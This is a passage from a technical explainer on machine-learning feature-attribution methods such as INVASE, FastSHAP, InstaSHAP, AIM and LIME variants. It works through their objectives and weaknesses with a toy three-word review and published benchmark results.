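For the toy review, the divergence is 0.193 with no words, 0.092 with "not" alone and 0 with both "great" and "not". Keeping both words is best if the penalty per word, λ, is below about 0.092. Keeping only "not" is best if λ is between about 0.092 and 0.101, and keeping neither is best if λ is higher. With INVASE, the user therefore doesn't have to choose K but still has to choose λ, and a small change in λ can reduce this explanation from two words to none.

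INVASE uses hard masks of zeros and ones, drawing each feature independently with the probability that the selector gives it. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) explains that no gradient can pass through such a mask from the predictor to the selector. INVASE therefore trains its selector by trial and error, using a third network, the baseline, which predicts the label from all the features. Each round of training has four steps.

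1. The selector gives every feature a probability, and INVASE draws a mask.
2. The predictor predicts the label from the kept features, and the baseline predicts it from the complete input.
3. INVASE subtracts the baseline's loss from the predictor's, which gives an estimate of the KL divergence, and adds λ for each feature kept.
4. The selector's weights change so that masks with a low total become more likely. The predictor and the baseline learn from their own prediction errors.

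The update in the last step follows the average of

(estimated divergence + λ|s|) × ∇ log π(s | x)

where π(s | x) is the probability that the selector draws the mask s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's weights. The selector moves against this direction, away from costly masks.

In reinforcement learning, this arrangement is called actor-critic training. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes the selector as the actor, the predictor as the critic, and the baseline as a way to reduce the variance of the updates. Some reviews are hard to classify from any set of words, and without a baseline every mask for such a review would look bad. Subtracting the baseline's loss removes the effect of the review's difficulty. This doesn't change which mask is best, because the baseline doesn't use the mask. Covert and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the baseline can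 be trained separately.

A true KL divergence can't be negative, but INVASE's estimate can be, because a predictor that uses fewer features may outperform an overfitted baseline. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021) accordingly describes the aim as finding a subset of features that predicts better than the full set by as much as possible. This aim makes sense when looking for features that predict a disease, but less so when explaining a trained model, which may depend on features that make its predictions worse.

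Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, returned to a fixed K and the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation but added a reward for brevity. Their method, VIBI, maximises I(t; y) − βI(x; t), where t is the selected part of the input x and β sets the importance of brevity. The aim is an explanation that is informative about the output y but retains as little of x as possible. Bang and colleagues want this to favour "great, thought-provoking" over "great, great", which is just as short but repeats itself. In training, though, the brevity term becomes a penalty on selection probabilities that differ from a distribution chosen in advance. This penalty doesn't compare the words' meanings, so it may not remove such repetition.

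*Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (2022) trained VIBI on the original labels instead of the black box's outputs. The extracted features were similar or better, and the paper concludes that imitating a particular black box is unnecessary. Explaining that black box still requires imitating it, even if finding useful features may not. When a model is accurate, its outputs are close to the labels, so the two versions of VIBI will often agree. They are most likely to differ on the model's mistakes, where an explanation of the model is most needed.

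### How FastSHAP learns Shapley values

FastSHAP's network returns additive scores. An obvious way to train such a network would be to compute Shapley values for many inputs with a slow method and fit the network to them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text, training a network based on the language model BERT to predict reference scores from a sampling method. Producing enough reliable reference scores can take a lot of computation.

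Jethani and colleagues avoided reference scores by going back to the regression behind KernelSHAP, in which the Shapley values are the scores with the lowest weighted squared error. FastSHAP minimises the same error across many inputs and classes at once:

E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x, y))²]

Here φᵢ(x, y) is the network's score for feature i, given input x and class y, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The outer average is over inputs from the data, classes drawn with equal probability, and masks drawn with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel.

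Each training step draws an input, a class and a mask, compares the change in output with the sum of the predicted scores, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. This requires the values of v for the sampled mask and for the empty and full sets, but no Shapley values. One mask gives little information about an input, but the Shapley values give the lowest average error over many masks, so training moves the network's predictions towards them.

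On the toy review, where all six masks have equal weight, the Shapley values of 0.1, −0.4 and 0 leave an average squared error of 0.06. Assigning the whole interaction to "not" gives scores of 0.4, −0.7 and 0 and doubles the error to 0.12. Assigning it all to "great" gives −0.2, −0.1 and 0, with the same error of 0.12. Training therefore favours splitting the interaction evenly. The error can't reach zero, because no additive scores fit this classifier exactly. A high training loss may mean the explainer is poor, or only that the features interact strongly.

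The regression yields Shapley values only if the scores add up to the total change in output, which is −0.3 for the toy review. Without this constraint, the lowest error belongs to scores of 0.22, −0.28 and 0.12, which give credit to "plot" although the classifier ignores it. FastSHAP enforces the constraint by measuring how far the sum of the scores is from the required total and spreading the difference evenly:

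φᵢ + (1/d) × [v(all) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ]

where v(all) is the output with every feature present and the sum runs over all d features. If the network returned 0.2, −0.35 and 0, the sum would be −0.15, so each score would fall by 0.05 to give 0.15, −0.4 and −0.05. Jethani and colleagues proved that this correction never moves the scores as a whole further from the true Shapley values. It can still make a single score worse. Here "great" and "not" improve, but "plot" loses its correct score of zero.

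Training can also penalize scores that miss the required total. In tests on census and bankruptcy data, correcting the scores during training gave the most accurate results, and adding the penalty made them less accurate. For images, Jethani and colleagues used neither the correction nor the penalty, so those scores need not add up to the required total and are not strictly estimates of Shapley values. The distortion is probably smaller than in the toy review, because an image has many patches and some of the sampled masks keep nearly all of them.

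Updates based on a single mask are noisy. FastSHAP reduces the noise by using several masks for each input, pairing each mask with its opposite, and computing the loss for all classes together. The proof that it returns exact Shapley values still assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a sufficiently flexible network.

Jethani and colleagues also trained FastSHAP on a marketing dataset with three rules for removing features: their surrogate, random draws and fixed baseline values. With all three, it had a similar computational advantage over methods that explain each input separately, so the advantage comes from learning across inputs rather than from the surrogate.

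### Learning interactions as well

Additive scores hide interactions between features, no matter how a method computes the scores. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) extends FastSHAP's squared error to include terms for pairs and larger groups of features. A group's term counts only when the mask keeps every feature in the group. On the toy review, adding a term for the pair "great" and "not" reduces the error to zero.

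Their own method, InstaSHAP, adds one more restriction. In FastSHAP, the score for "great" can depend on the whole review. In InstaSHAP, each term can depend only on the features it names, so the term for "great" has the same value wherever the word has the same value as a feature. With outputs measured from v(∅), InstaSHAP minimises

E[(v(S) − Σ φ_T(x_T))²]

where the sum runs over the groups T that lie entirely within S and have no more than a chosen number of members. The result is a generalized additive model, or GAM, a kind of model that people can inspect by plotting each term. To recover the Shapley values, InstaSHAP divides each term equally among its members. The user can see both the scores and the interactions behind them, such as the −0.6 between "great" and "not".

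On synthetic data, InstaSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP. Enouen and Liu generated these data from functions with a limited order of interaction, which suits InstaSHAP's restriction. On real data, they compared ordinary neural networks with GAMs.

| Task | Neural network | GAM without interactions | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike demand (normalised squared error, lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
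| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species from photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the two tabular tasks, adding a few interactions closed the gap. Bike demand, for instance, depends on the hour differently on workdays than on weekends. On the photographs, the GAM's gap remained large even with terms covering three-by-three blocks of patches.

Enouen and Liu propose this comparison as a test of whether to trust Shapley values on a given task. If a GAM without interactions matches the black box's accuracy, they consider the Shapley values generally trustworthy, and if it doesn't, they advise caution. A gap in accuracy is hard to interpret because, as they acknowledge, the GAM may be poorly designed or trained. Equal accuracy isn't conclusive either, since two models can make different mistakes at the same rate. A GAM that reproduces the black box's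 individual predictions is more convincing evidence, and Enouen and Liu also suggest testing for this.

### Why train one explainer for all inputs

FastSHAP uses the masks it draws for each review to train a single network that explains all reviews. If "not" reverses praise in thousands of training reviews, the network can learn the pattern from only a few masks of each. LIME could do little with so few masks because it explains each review using only that review's queries. Sharing information across reviews also lets an instance-wise method explain a new review if the training data contained similar ones.

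Training an explainer may not take much data. FastSHAP remained competitive with other image explainers after training on only 10% of Imagenette, or about 950 photographs. But its network was pretrained on ImageNet, the much larger collection from which Imagenette comes, and an explainer for hospital records would rarely have comparable pretraining.

Learned selectors also place fewer constraints on the model that imitates the black box. LIME's linear model must both imitate the black box and be simple enough for a person to read. Bang and colleagues point out that VIBI divides these tasks between two networks, a selector and a predictor, and the same is true of L2X. Nobody has to read the predictor, so it can be as complicated as the black box requires. It could learn that "not" reverses "great", which no additive model can represent. However, the user sees only the selected words and has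 to guess how they combine.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues argue that learned explainers are the only explainers that are trained on a measure of fidelity and can explain an input in one pass. But the measure is an average over the training data. If one applicant in ten thousand has an unusual combination of income and debts, a wrong explanation for her barely changes the average, so training is unlikely to correct it. An additive explainer would use as many queries for her as for anyone else.

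The single pass matters most when queries are slow or many explanations are needed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that developers can train FastSHAP in advance and give their users fast explanations. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) used FastSHAP to explain vision-language models, which take images and text together. An accurate KernelSHAP estimate can need thousands of passes through such a model for one input.

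L2X doesn't query the black box when it explains a new input, and FastSHAP needs at most the outputs for the full and empty inputs. This makes them fast, but it also means that they describe the black box as it was when they were trained. If a bank updates its credit model, LIME's explanations will reflect the new model the same day, but an instance-wise explainer's will be based on the old model until the bank retrains the explainer.

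## The case for combining them: the AIM method

AIM trains one network to produce a small linear model for any input. Like LIME, it gives every feature a score, and like L2X, it explains a new input in a single pass. Vo and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. The name refers to an "additive instance-wise approach" to interpreting models with several classes.

The case for AIM starts from faults in both families of explainer. LIME fits each explanation from scratch, so it can't use the fact that similar reviews should have similar explanations. It also relies on random masks, and only a tiny share of the possible masks for a long review preserve the original prediction. A linear model fitted to a few thousand random masks may therefore learn little about the prediction it should explain.

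Selection methods such as L2X and VIBI return one set of words per input, so a user can't see which words supported a different class. They also need K before training, and changing K can change how L2X ranks the words. These limits don't apply to every instance-wise explainer, though. INVASE has no fixed K, and FastSHAP scores every class without using K in training.

### Three networks and two losses

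AIM trains three networks together.

- The explainer reads the whole input and returns a matrix of weights, W, with a row for each feature and a column for each class.
- The selector gives each feature a probability of staying, and AIM draws its masks from these probabilities.
- The approximator predicts the black box's label from the masked input, as the predictor does in L2X.

The first loss trains the linear model to imitate the black box on masked inputs:

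L₁ = E[CE(ỹ, softmax(Wᵀz))]

Here z is a mask and ỹ is the label the black box gives to the masked input. Wᵀz adds up the rows of W for the features that the mask keeps, which gives each class a total, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to ỹ. To get ỹ, AIM queries the black box on masked inputs during training, which L2X never does.

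For the three-word review "great", "not", "plot", the explainer might return these weights:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0 | 2 |
| "not" | 4 | 0 |
| "plot" | 0 | 0 |

The explainer in the text experiments replaces negative values with zero, so no weight is below zero. A word that counts against the "positive" class therefore has to appear as a weight for the "negative" class.

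| Words kept | Black box's probability of "positive" | Linear model's probability of "positive" | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.9 | 0.88 | positive |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.02 | negative |
| "great" and "not" | 0.2 | 0.12 | negative |

The linear model gets every label right, although no additive model can fit this classifier's probabilities. Labels are easier to fit because outputs of 0.4 and 0.02 both count as "negative", but they also carry less information. Adding "great" to "not" lowers the black box's output from 0.4 to 0.2 but raises the linear model's from 0.02 to 0.12, so the weights don't show that "great" made this review more negative.

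The second loss trains the selector and the approximator:

L₂ = E[CE(y, G(z ⊙ x))]

where y is the black box's label for the full input x, z ⊙ x is the masked input, and G is the approximator. It comes from the same lower bound on mutual information that L2X uses, but it has a different purpose. L2X's selector chooses the explanation, while AIM's only supplies masks for the explainer to learn from. Vo and colleagues describe this as a balance between exploration and exploitation. Random draws produce masks with different labels, which the explainer needs in order to learn about each class. The second loss steers the draws towards masks that preserve the original label.

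AIM keeps or drops each word separately, so the number of words kept varies from mask to mask. It relaxes each binary choice with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 0.2.

The full objective is

L₁ + αL₂ + βE[‖W‖₂,₁]

where α and β set the balance between the terms. The last term is a sparsity penalty. In its usual form for selecting features, it adds up the lengths of the rows of W, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This pushes whole rows towards zero, so that only a few words keep any weight.

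To explain a prediction, AIM takes the column for the black box's predicted label and ranks the features by their weights in it. Users can increase K by taking more features from the ranking, or explain another class by using that class's column, without retraining.

Reading a single column works only because of the sparsity penalty. Softmax depends on the differences between the class totals, so adding 5 to both of the weights for "plot" would make it the top word in both columns without changing any probability. The first loss would also stay the same, so only the penalty favours the smaller weights. Comparing columns would be safer, because the extra 5 cancels in the difference.

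### How AIM performed on text

The main experiment used IMDB film reviews, HateXplain (social-media posts that are either normal or hateful and offensive), and AG News (news items sorted into four topics), each with a different kind of neural network as the black box. Vo and colleagues took ten words from each explanation, replaced the rest with zeros, and measured post-hoc accuracy. They averaged the results over five initializations.

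| Post-hoc accuracy | AIM | L2X | LIME | VIBI | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.62% | 84.80% | 79.00% | 56.80% | 71.70% |
| HateXplain | 92.98% | 75.32% | 80.56% | 67.25% | 66.28% |
| AG News | 97.92% | 90.13% | 86.64% | 66.58% | 76.10% |

FI (Functional Information) is a gradient-based method. AIM came first on all three datasets, with the largest lead on IMDB. LIME did better than L2X on HateXplain and much better than VIBI on all three datasets, so training across inputs doesn't guarantee a higher score. AIM took minutes to train, like L2X and VIBI, while LIME took hours.

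The scores are easier to compare within a dataset than between datasets, because text lengths differ. Ten words are a small part of a typical film review but more than a third of one AG News item in the paper, which has 27 words.

The team tuned every method for the highest post-hoc accuracy, the same measure it reports. This probably explains little of AIM's lead, because AIM's IMDB score stayed between 99.10% and 99.62% as α changed. LIME was more sensitive, scoring between 67% and 79% on IMDB depending on its kernel width. It used 5,000 masks per review and might have scored higher with more.

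It may also have helped AIM that it can name a word more than once if the word recurs in the text, whereas LIME names each word only once. For one scathing review, AIM's list included "worst" three times and LIME's included it once. If the test kept only one copy of each word that LIME named, AIM's explanations gave the black box more copies of the strongest words. VIBI's designers wanted to avoid such repetition, but Vo and colleagues count it as a virtue, and their "brevity" score improves when the ten words form fewer groups of duplicates and synonyms.

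Another of their scores, "purity", measures the share of the ten words that are punctuation or stop words (common words such as "the"). On IMDB this was 8% for AIM, 13% for L2X and 37% for LIME. A low share makes an explanation easier to read, but it isn't evidence of fidelity. Lists of stop words usually include "not", so an explainer that correctly selected "not" in the toy review would get a worse score. LIME's newsgroup explanation was useful because it included words that looked meaningless.

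### What the students could tell from ten words

Vo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 30 university students to guess the sentiment of 50 IMDB reviews from ten words per review. Each student saw one set of explanations from each of AIM, L2X and LIME, without knowing which method had produced which set. The students could also answer "neutral / can't decide".

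| | AIM | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out neutral answers | 90.10% | 83.03% | 84.13% |
| Neutral answers | 8.41% | 12.22% | 19.22% |

Excluding neutral answers favors LIME, because the words it selected left students undecided most often. If neutral answers count as failures, the share of correct answers is roughly 83% for AIM, 73% for L2X and 68% for LIME, which widens AIM's lead and puts L2X ahead of LIME.

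The study measured how well the words convey a review's sentiment, not how the classifier reached its prediction. It used only reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the sentiment and the prediction always matched. A list of strongly negative words from a negative review would score well even if the classifier had relied on something else.

### Hiding the prediction in the weights

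In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues had already warned that a network which reads an input and returns the parameters of a linear model for it could use those parameters to encode the target. AIM's design is similar. Its explainer reads the whole review, so it could infer the label and then put a large weight on any word that usually stays in the masks.

AIM's objective doesn't rule this out. Unlike L2X and INVASE, AIM has no limit or penalty on the number of words the selector keeps, because its sparsity penalty applies only to the explainer's weights.

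Suppose the selector always keeps all three words of the toy review. The black box then always receives the full review and predicts "negative", and the approximator can easily learn to do the same. The explainer could give "not" a weight of 5 for "negative" and every other word a weight of zero, or it could give the 5 to "plot" instead. Both linear models assign "negative" a probability of 0.993, and the losses and the sparsity penalty are identical. But the second explanation is false, because the black box doesn't use "plot".

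Varied masks prevent this. When a mask keeps only "great" and "plot", the black box predicts "positive". A linear model that relies on "plot" gives that label a probability below 0.01, which makes the first loss large. AIM's weights therefore depend on real effects only as long as the selector keeps varying its masks. The second loss favors less varied masks, because the approximator's task gets easier as more words stay. In Vo and colleagues' ablation, AIM did much worse without the selector, which suggests that the trained selector does supply useful masks.

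The scoring method is stronger evidence. The trick could inflate a score from a network that trained with the selector, such as AIM's approximator. Post-hoc accuracy uses the original black box, which didn't train with the explainer and so can't have learned any code from it. If AIM named only "plot", the black box would return 0.5, which doesn't support "negative".

The black box assigns a label even to ten irrelevant words, so a useless explanation can still match the original label by chance. With two equally common labels, this would happen about half the time. VIBI's 56.80% on IMDB is not far above that level, but AIM's ten words lead the black box to its original label 99.62% of the time, which is far too often to be chance.

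A less obvious kind of encoding can still pass the test. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine reviews that describe both a film and the reviewer's day. Suppose the day was "terrible" and the film was "not great". An explainer could read "not great", conclude that the review is negative, then name "terrible" because that word is more often a sign of a bad review. A black box given only "terrible" would probably answer "negative", so the explanation would pass. The same explanation would be faithful if the black box had wrongly taken "terrible" to describe the film, but post-hoc accuracy would be the same in both cases.

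AIM's first loss wouldn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. If the black box predicts "negative" whenever the mask keeps "terrible", the explainer should give the word a high weight for "negative". That weight correctly describes how the black box responds to fragments of the review, but it may not describe how the black box used the word in the complete text.

### Evidence for one class only

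AIM looks up the predicted label before it chooses a column, which creates another risk. The chosen column contains the words that support the prediction, so the explanation tends to omit words that support another class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that an explanation built for the predicted class can make that class look likelier than it is. In their example, a hospital note says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but without the word "denies" it might appear to be 80%. They list LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP among the methods that produce a separate explanation for each class, and AIM also fits their definition.

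AIM's results are consistent with this. On all three datasets, the black box was on average more confident in its original label when given only AIM's ten words than when given the full text. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a label with probability p, rose by 0.20 on IMDB, 1.09 on AG News and 1.40 on HateXplain. A rise of 1.40 multiplies the odds by about four, enough to turn a probability of 70% into 90%. Vo and colleagues present the rise as a sign that AIM finds the important words, but it could also mean that the explanations leave out evidence against the prediction. The zeros that replace the other words may also affect the black box's confidence.

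For L2X, LIME, VIBI and FI, confidence usually fell, and on IMDB it fell sharply. Those methods lost evidence for the prediction, which is a more serious fault than raising confidence if the aim is to preserve the label. But an ideal selection in the sense of *Have We Learned to Explain?* would leave the probabilities unchanged, and AIM's selections on HateXplain and AG News raise confidence above its original level.

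Jethani and colleagues advise readers of such explanations to look at every class, although they doubt that people will have the time. AIM makes this easier than LIME does, because one pass returns the columns for all classes. On the toy review, a reader who saw only the "negative" column would learn about "not" but miss that "great" was evidence for "positive". Comparing columns takes more work when there are many classes, and AIM's explanations for individual classes were less reliable on AG News, which has four topics, than on IMDB.

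### Whether AIM was the first

Vo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, AIM was the first method to combine the additive and instance-wise approaches in an end-to-end system that explains several classes. They also described explaining every class from a single matrix as novel. They acknowledged earlier hybrids that find the training examples most relevant to an input and then fit a local linear model to them, but noted that the reported results for those methods covered only tabular data.

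FastSHAP is a more serious challenge to the claim. Jethani and colleagues posted it in July 2021, before AIM appeared. It also learns additive scores across many inputs and returns them for every class in one pass. For photographs in ten classes, it returned ten 14-by-14 grids of scores, the same arrangement as AIM's matrix of features by classes. It worked on images and tables. Vo and colleagues cite FastSHAP, but only as a way to reduce the computation needed for attribution.

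The broad claim to be first is therefore wrong. AIM does differ from FastSHAP in how it learns the scores.

| | AIM | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Drawn by a selector that trains with the explainer | Drawn from the fixed Shapley kernel |
| What the additive model fits | The black box's label | The value function, such as a class probability |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Intended result | Weights that reproduce the labels | Shapley values |

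The learned masks are AIM's main addition, but they make its weights harder to verify. A researcher can check FastSHAP's scores against the true Shapley values, whereas AIM's weights have no target outside its own training. They depend on which masks the selector draws, and two trained selectors may draw different ones. Two sets of weights could each fit their own masks perfectly and still disagree, and neither would be wrong by AIM's objective. Users therefore have to judge AIM by indirect measures such as post-hoc accuracy.

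The AIM experiments didn't include FastSHAP or REAL-X, the instance-wise method designed to prevent encoding. A direct comparison with FastSHAP would show how much the learned masks contribute. AIM would probably do better than FastSHAP on post-hoc accuracy, because AIM trains on the black box's labels, while FastSHAP aims to divide credit for the black box's output. FastSHAP might do better on a test of how well each method's scores predict the black box's probabilities on new masks.

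Vo and colleagues ran all of AIM's experiments themselves, and independent tests are hard to find. The paper's public code repository, isVy08's *AIM*, provides trained black-box models, processed datasets and evaluation scripts for the text experiments, along with code for tests on handwritten digits. Other researchers could use it to score the same explanations differently. Some later work on combining the two families builds on other methods, such as Enouen and Liu's InstaSHAP, which builds on FastSHAP.

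## How badly chosen samples distort an additive explanation

AIM has a selector because its designers thought that an additive explainer drawing masks at random often learns from bad ones. Vo and colleagues call such draws "poorly-conditioned samples", a phrase that covers three separate faults:

- The masks may rarely preserve the prediction that needs explaining.
- They may remove the same features together so often that the regression can't tell those features apart.
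- They may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so that the black box's outputs on them mean little.

Drawing more masks can help the regression, but it cures neither of the other faults.

### Masks that rarely preserve the prediction

Vo and colleagues assert that few masks of a long text preserve the prediction, but don't count them. In the three-word review "great", "not", "plot", four of the eight masks keep "not" and still give a negative label, and two of those give exactly the original 0.2. In a long review, the share of masks that preserve the prediction must depend on the writing. A review with a dozen insults will probably stay negative after losing half its words, but one that expresses its verdict in a single phrase may not.

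A sample of only masks that preserve the prediction would be no better. If every mask kept both "great" and "not", the output would always be 0.2 and every word would score zero. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) makes this opposite complaint about tabular data, where LIME adds random noise to the input's values. If the input is far from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, nearly all the noisy copies get the same label. Both complaints can be right, because deleting half the words of a review changes the input much more than adding a little noise does.

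Vo and colleagues ran an ablation on AIM, removing parts of the method and remeasuring post-hoc accuracy on IMDB reviews.

| Version | Post-hoc accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full AIM | 99.62% |
| Full AIM, but with words ranked by the selector's probabilities | 80.23% |
| Selector trained without the explainer | 80.71% |
| Explainer trained without the selector, on uniformly drawn masks | 61.66% |

The last version samples masks as LIME does: it picks a random number of words to keep and then picks the words at random. But it is still a learned explainer, so its network must learn from masks spread over 25,000 training reviews and then produce weights for reviews it has never seen. LIME drew 5,000 masks for each review and fitted a regression to that review alone. It scored 79.00% on the same test with random masks, so they can't fully account for the ablated network's drop to 61.66%. The ablation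 shows that AIM's explainer needs its learned masks, but it is weak evidence of how much LIME would gain from them.

### Words that the masks remove together

LIME's regression has a row for each mask and a column for each word. Suppose every mask of the toy review either keeps both "great" and "not" or drops both, so the two columns are identical. The black box gives 0.2 with both words and 0.5 with neither. The regression can therefore estimate their combined contribution, −0.3, but not how to divide it between the two words. Scores of 0.1 and −0.4 fit the sample perfectly, and so do 5 and −5.3.

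A small ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the scores, breaks the tie in favor of the smallest scores, −0.15 each. "Great" now appears to count against the "positive" class as much as "not" does. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting how well the linear model fits the sampled masks, but that wouldn't reveal the problem here because the fit is almost perfect.

If only one mask in the sample separates "not" from "great", the scores depend heavily on which word that mask keeps. If it keeps only "great", where the output is 0.9, least squares gives "great" 0.4 and "not" −0.7. If it keeps only "not", where the output is 0.4, "great" gets −0.2 and "not" gets −0.1. A regression this sensitive to small changes in its data is ill-conditioned.

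With three words and thousands of masks, this would almost never happen by chance, but LIME's sampling does cause a milder overlap. LIME picks how many words to keep before it picks which ones, so a mask that keeps one word tends to keep others too. In a long review, any two columns have a correlation of about one third before weighting. Telling two words apart then takes roughly one and a half times as many masks as it would if LIME kept or dropped each word by a separate coin toss.

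### How the kernel width changes the scores

LIME weights each mask by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the mask's distance from the full review and σ is the kernel width. With the Euclidean distance that Knab and colleagues give in their survey, D² is the number of words removed, so each removed word multiplies the weight by exp(−1/σ²). As the kernel narrows, the scores come to depend only on the full review and the masks that drop one word. They approach −0.2 for "great" and −0.7 for "not", the same scores as deleting each word in turn. When all eight masks counted equally, the scores were 0.1 for "great" and −0.4 for "not", so narrowing the kernel changes the sign of the score for "great".

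Between these extremes, if LIME draws all the masks equally often, the score for "great" is −0.2 + 0.6p, where

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1/σ²))

is the share of the total weight that falls on masks without a given word. The score crosses zero at a width of about 1.2. According to Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, LIME's code sets the width by default to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For three features, that is 1.3, and "great" would score 0.01. Stadler and colleagues write the kernel with 2σ² in place of σ², which would make it 0.06.

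Neither sign is a mistake, because a wide kernel averages the effect of "great" over contexts with and without "not", while a narrow one measures its effect in the review as written. But a user who sees only the scores can't tell which effect they describe. The default width is a poor guide, because it depends on the number of features and not on how sharply the model's output curves near the input. Stadler and colleagues suspect that it simply worked best in the developers' experiments. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider it too wide to count as local.

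By default, LIME's software fits the scores with a ridge penalty of 1. Narrowing the kernel shrinks the weights but leaves the penalty unchanged, so below some width the penalty outweighs the data. The table shows the effect on the toy review if LIME draws 5,000 masks, 625 of each kind.

| Kernel width | "great", no penalty | "not", no penalty | "great", penalty of 1 | "not", penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
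| Very wide | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.54 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.69 | −0.17 | −0.63 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.70 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a width of 0.25, a mask that drops one word has about one ten-millionth of the full review's weight. The penalty then outweighs any possible improvement in fit, so LIME assigns no importance to any word. At 0.4, the ranking of the words is unchanged, but both scores shrink by almost half.

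Tan, Tian and Li designed GLIME (2023) to deal with vanishing weights. As Khadka and colleagues describe it, GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, so it draws nearby samples more often without down-weighting distant ones afterwards. On the toy review at a width of 0.4, 5,000 such draws would give scores of about −0.18 and −0.63, close to the values without a penalty. GLIME wouldn't help at a width of 0.25, though, because it would drop a given word only about once in nine million draws.

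Long reviews add another difficulty because few sampled masks stay close to the original text. If LIME chooses the number of words to keep uniformly, only about 22 of 5,000 masks of a 231-word review drop exactly one word. A kernel narrow enough to exclude the other masks would leave no evidence about more than 200 of the words. In practice, users explaining predictions on long texts have to accept a wide kernel, which gives scores that average over versions of the text with many words removed.

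### Three repairs to LIME

Knab and colleagues point out that low fidelity can come from badly placed samples or from a linear model too simple for the region it covers. Recent fixes address one or both problems.

Stadler and colleagues borrowed from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics about getting the most information from few measurements. They place the samples where a weighted linear fit can estimate its coefficients most precisely. With one feature, this means two points at equal distances on either side of the input. They use the remaining queries on slightly shifted copies of those points, so that the fit reflects the average slope of a jagged function.

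Their test used a smooth function of one feature, eleven inputs to explain and only ten samples per explanation. Over 100 runs, the designed samples gave a lower average error than LIME's at ten of the eleven inputs. The reductions ranged from almost nothing to 21%. At the remaining input, on the edge of the range, the error was 35% higher.

The correlations between the fitted line and the curve show a clearer benefit. With one feature, changing the line's slope doesn't change the correlation unless the slope changes sign. At one input with a very narrow kernel, the average correlation was 0.96 for the designed samples and 0.39 for LIME's, which implies that LIME got the direction of the effect wrong in roughly three runs out of ten. The experiment doesn't show how well the design works with many features. It also relied on a kernel width chosen for each input by running LIME repeatedly,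 which uses queries the design is meant to save.

ABLE, a method by Khadka and colleagues, searches for the decision boundary instead of relying on random samples to cross it. It adds a little noise to the input and then runs an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that flips the model's label. A second attack starts from the result and flips the label back. The end points of the two attacks lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to 150 such pairs.

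Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks trained on six tabular datasets. They measured fidelity with R², which is 1 when the local model reproduces the black box's probabilities exactly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting their average.

| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| ABLE, best variant | 0.906 |
| ABLE, variant that uses only queries | 0.831 |
| CALIME | 0.612 |
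| LIME | 0.502 |
| GLIME | 0.502 |

ABLE's variants scored highest on 16 of the 18 networks. GLIME was no more faithful than LIME here, although its explanations were slightly more stable.

The gap between ABLE's and LIME's scores probably overstates the difference in quality, because each method is scored on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's samples lie within 0.2 of the input, on features scaled to unit variance. On a table with 23 features, LIME's samples lie almost 5 away on average before weighting, and a linear model is much harder to fit over that distance. Widening ABLE's radius to 1 lowered its fidelity only slightly, but that radius is still small compared with LIME's distances.

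ABLE's best variant also needs the model's gradients, so it can't explain a black box. Its coefficients describe the nearest part of the decision boundary, which may be far from the input. If a loan applicant was refused by a wide margin, the coefficients show which changes would matter close to approval, and those may differ from the changes that would matter now.

Shrestha and colleagues developed HF-LIME, which draws samples directly from the region the kernel covers, a technique taken from an earlier method, LEMON. HF-LIME also replaces the straight line with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which join straight pieces where the slope changes. They compared the three methods on five tabular datasets, with three classifiers and six kernel widths.

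On average, LEMON's root-mean-square error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON still fits a linear model, so most of the improvement came from better samples. HF-LIME's splines removed about a third of the remaining error.

LIME's errors at the default kernel width are suspiciously large. For a naive Bayes classifier on the wine dataset, its error was 0.652 on a scale of probabilities, although always guessing 0.5 could never give an error above 0.5. The test points may explain this, because they spread as far as the kernel does, to 2.7 standard deviations per feature on this dataset if the features have unit variance. LIME's samples spread only as far as the training data, so its linear model has to extrapolate. The comparison is fairer at narrow widths, where HF-LIME also had the lower error in most cases.

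A surrogate that fits better doesn't always give better scores. HF-LIME scores a feature by combining the coefficients of all the pieces that involve it. MARS can represent a straight line with a slope of 1 as two pieces that meet at a point, one with a coefficient of 1 and the other with −1. Simply adding these coefficients would give the feature a score of zero, even though the surrogate fits perfectly.

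### Inputs the model has never seen

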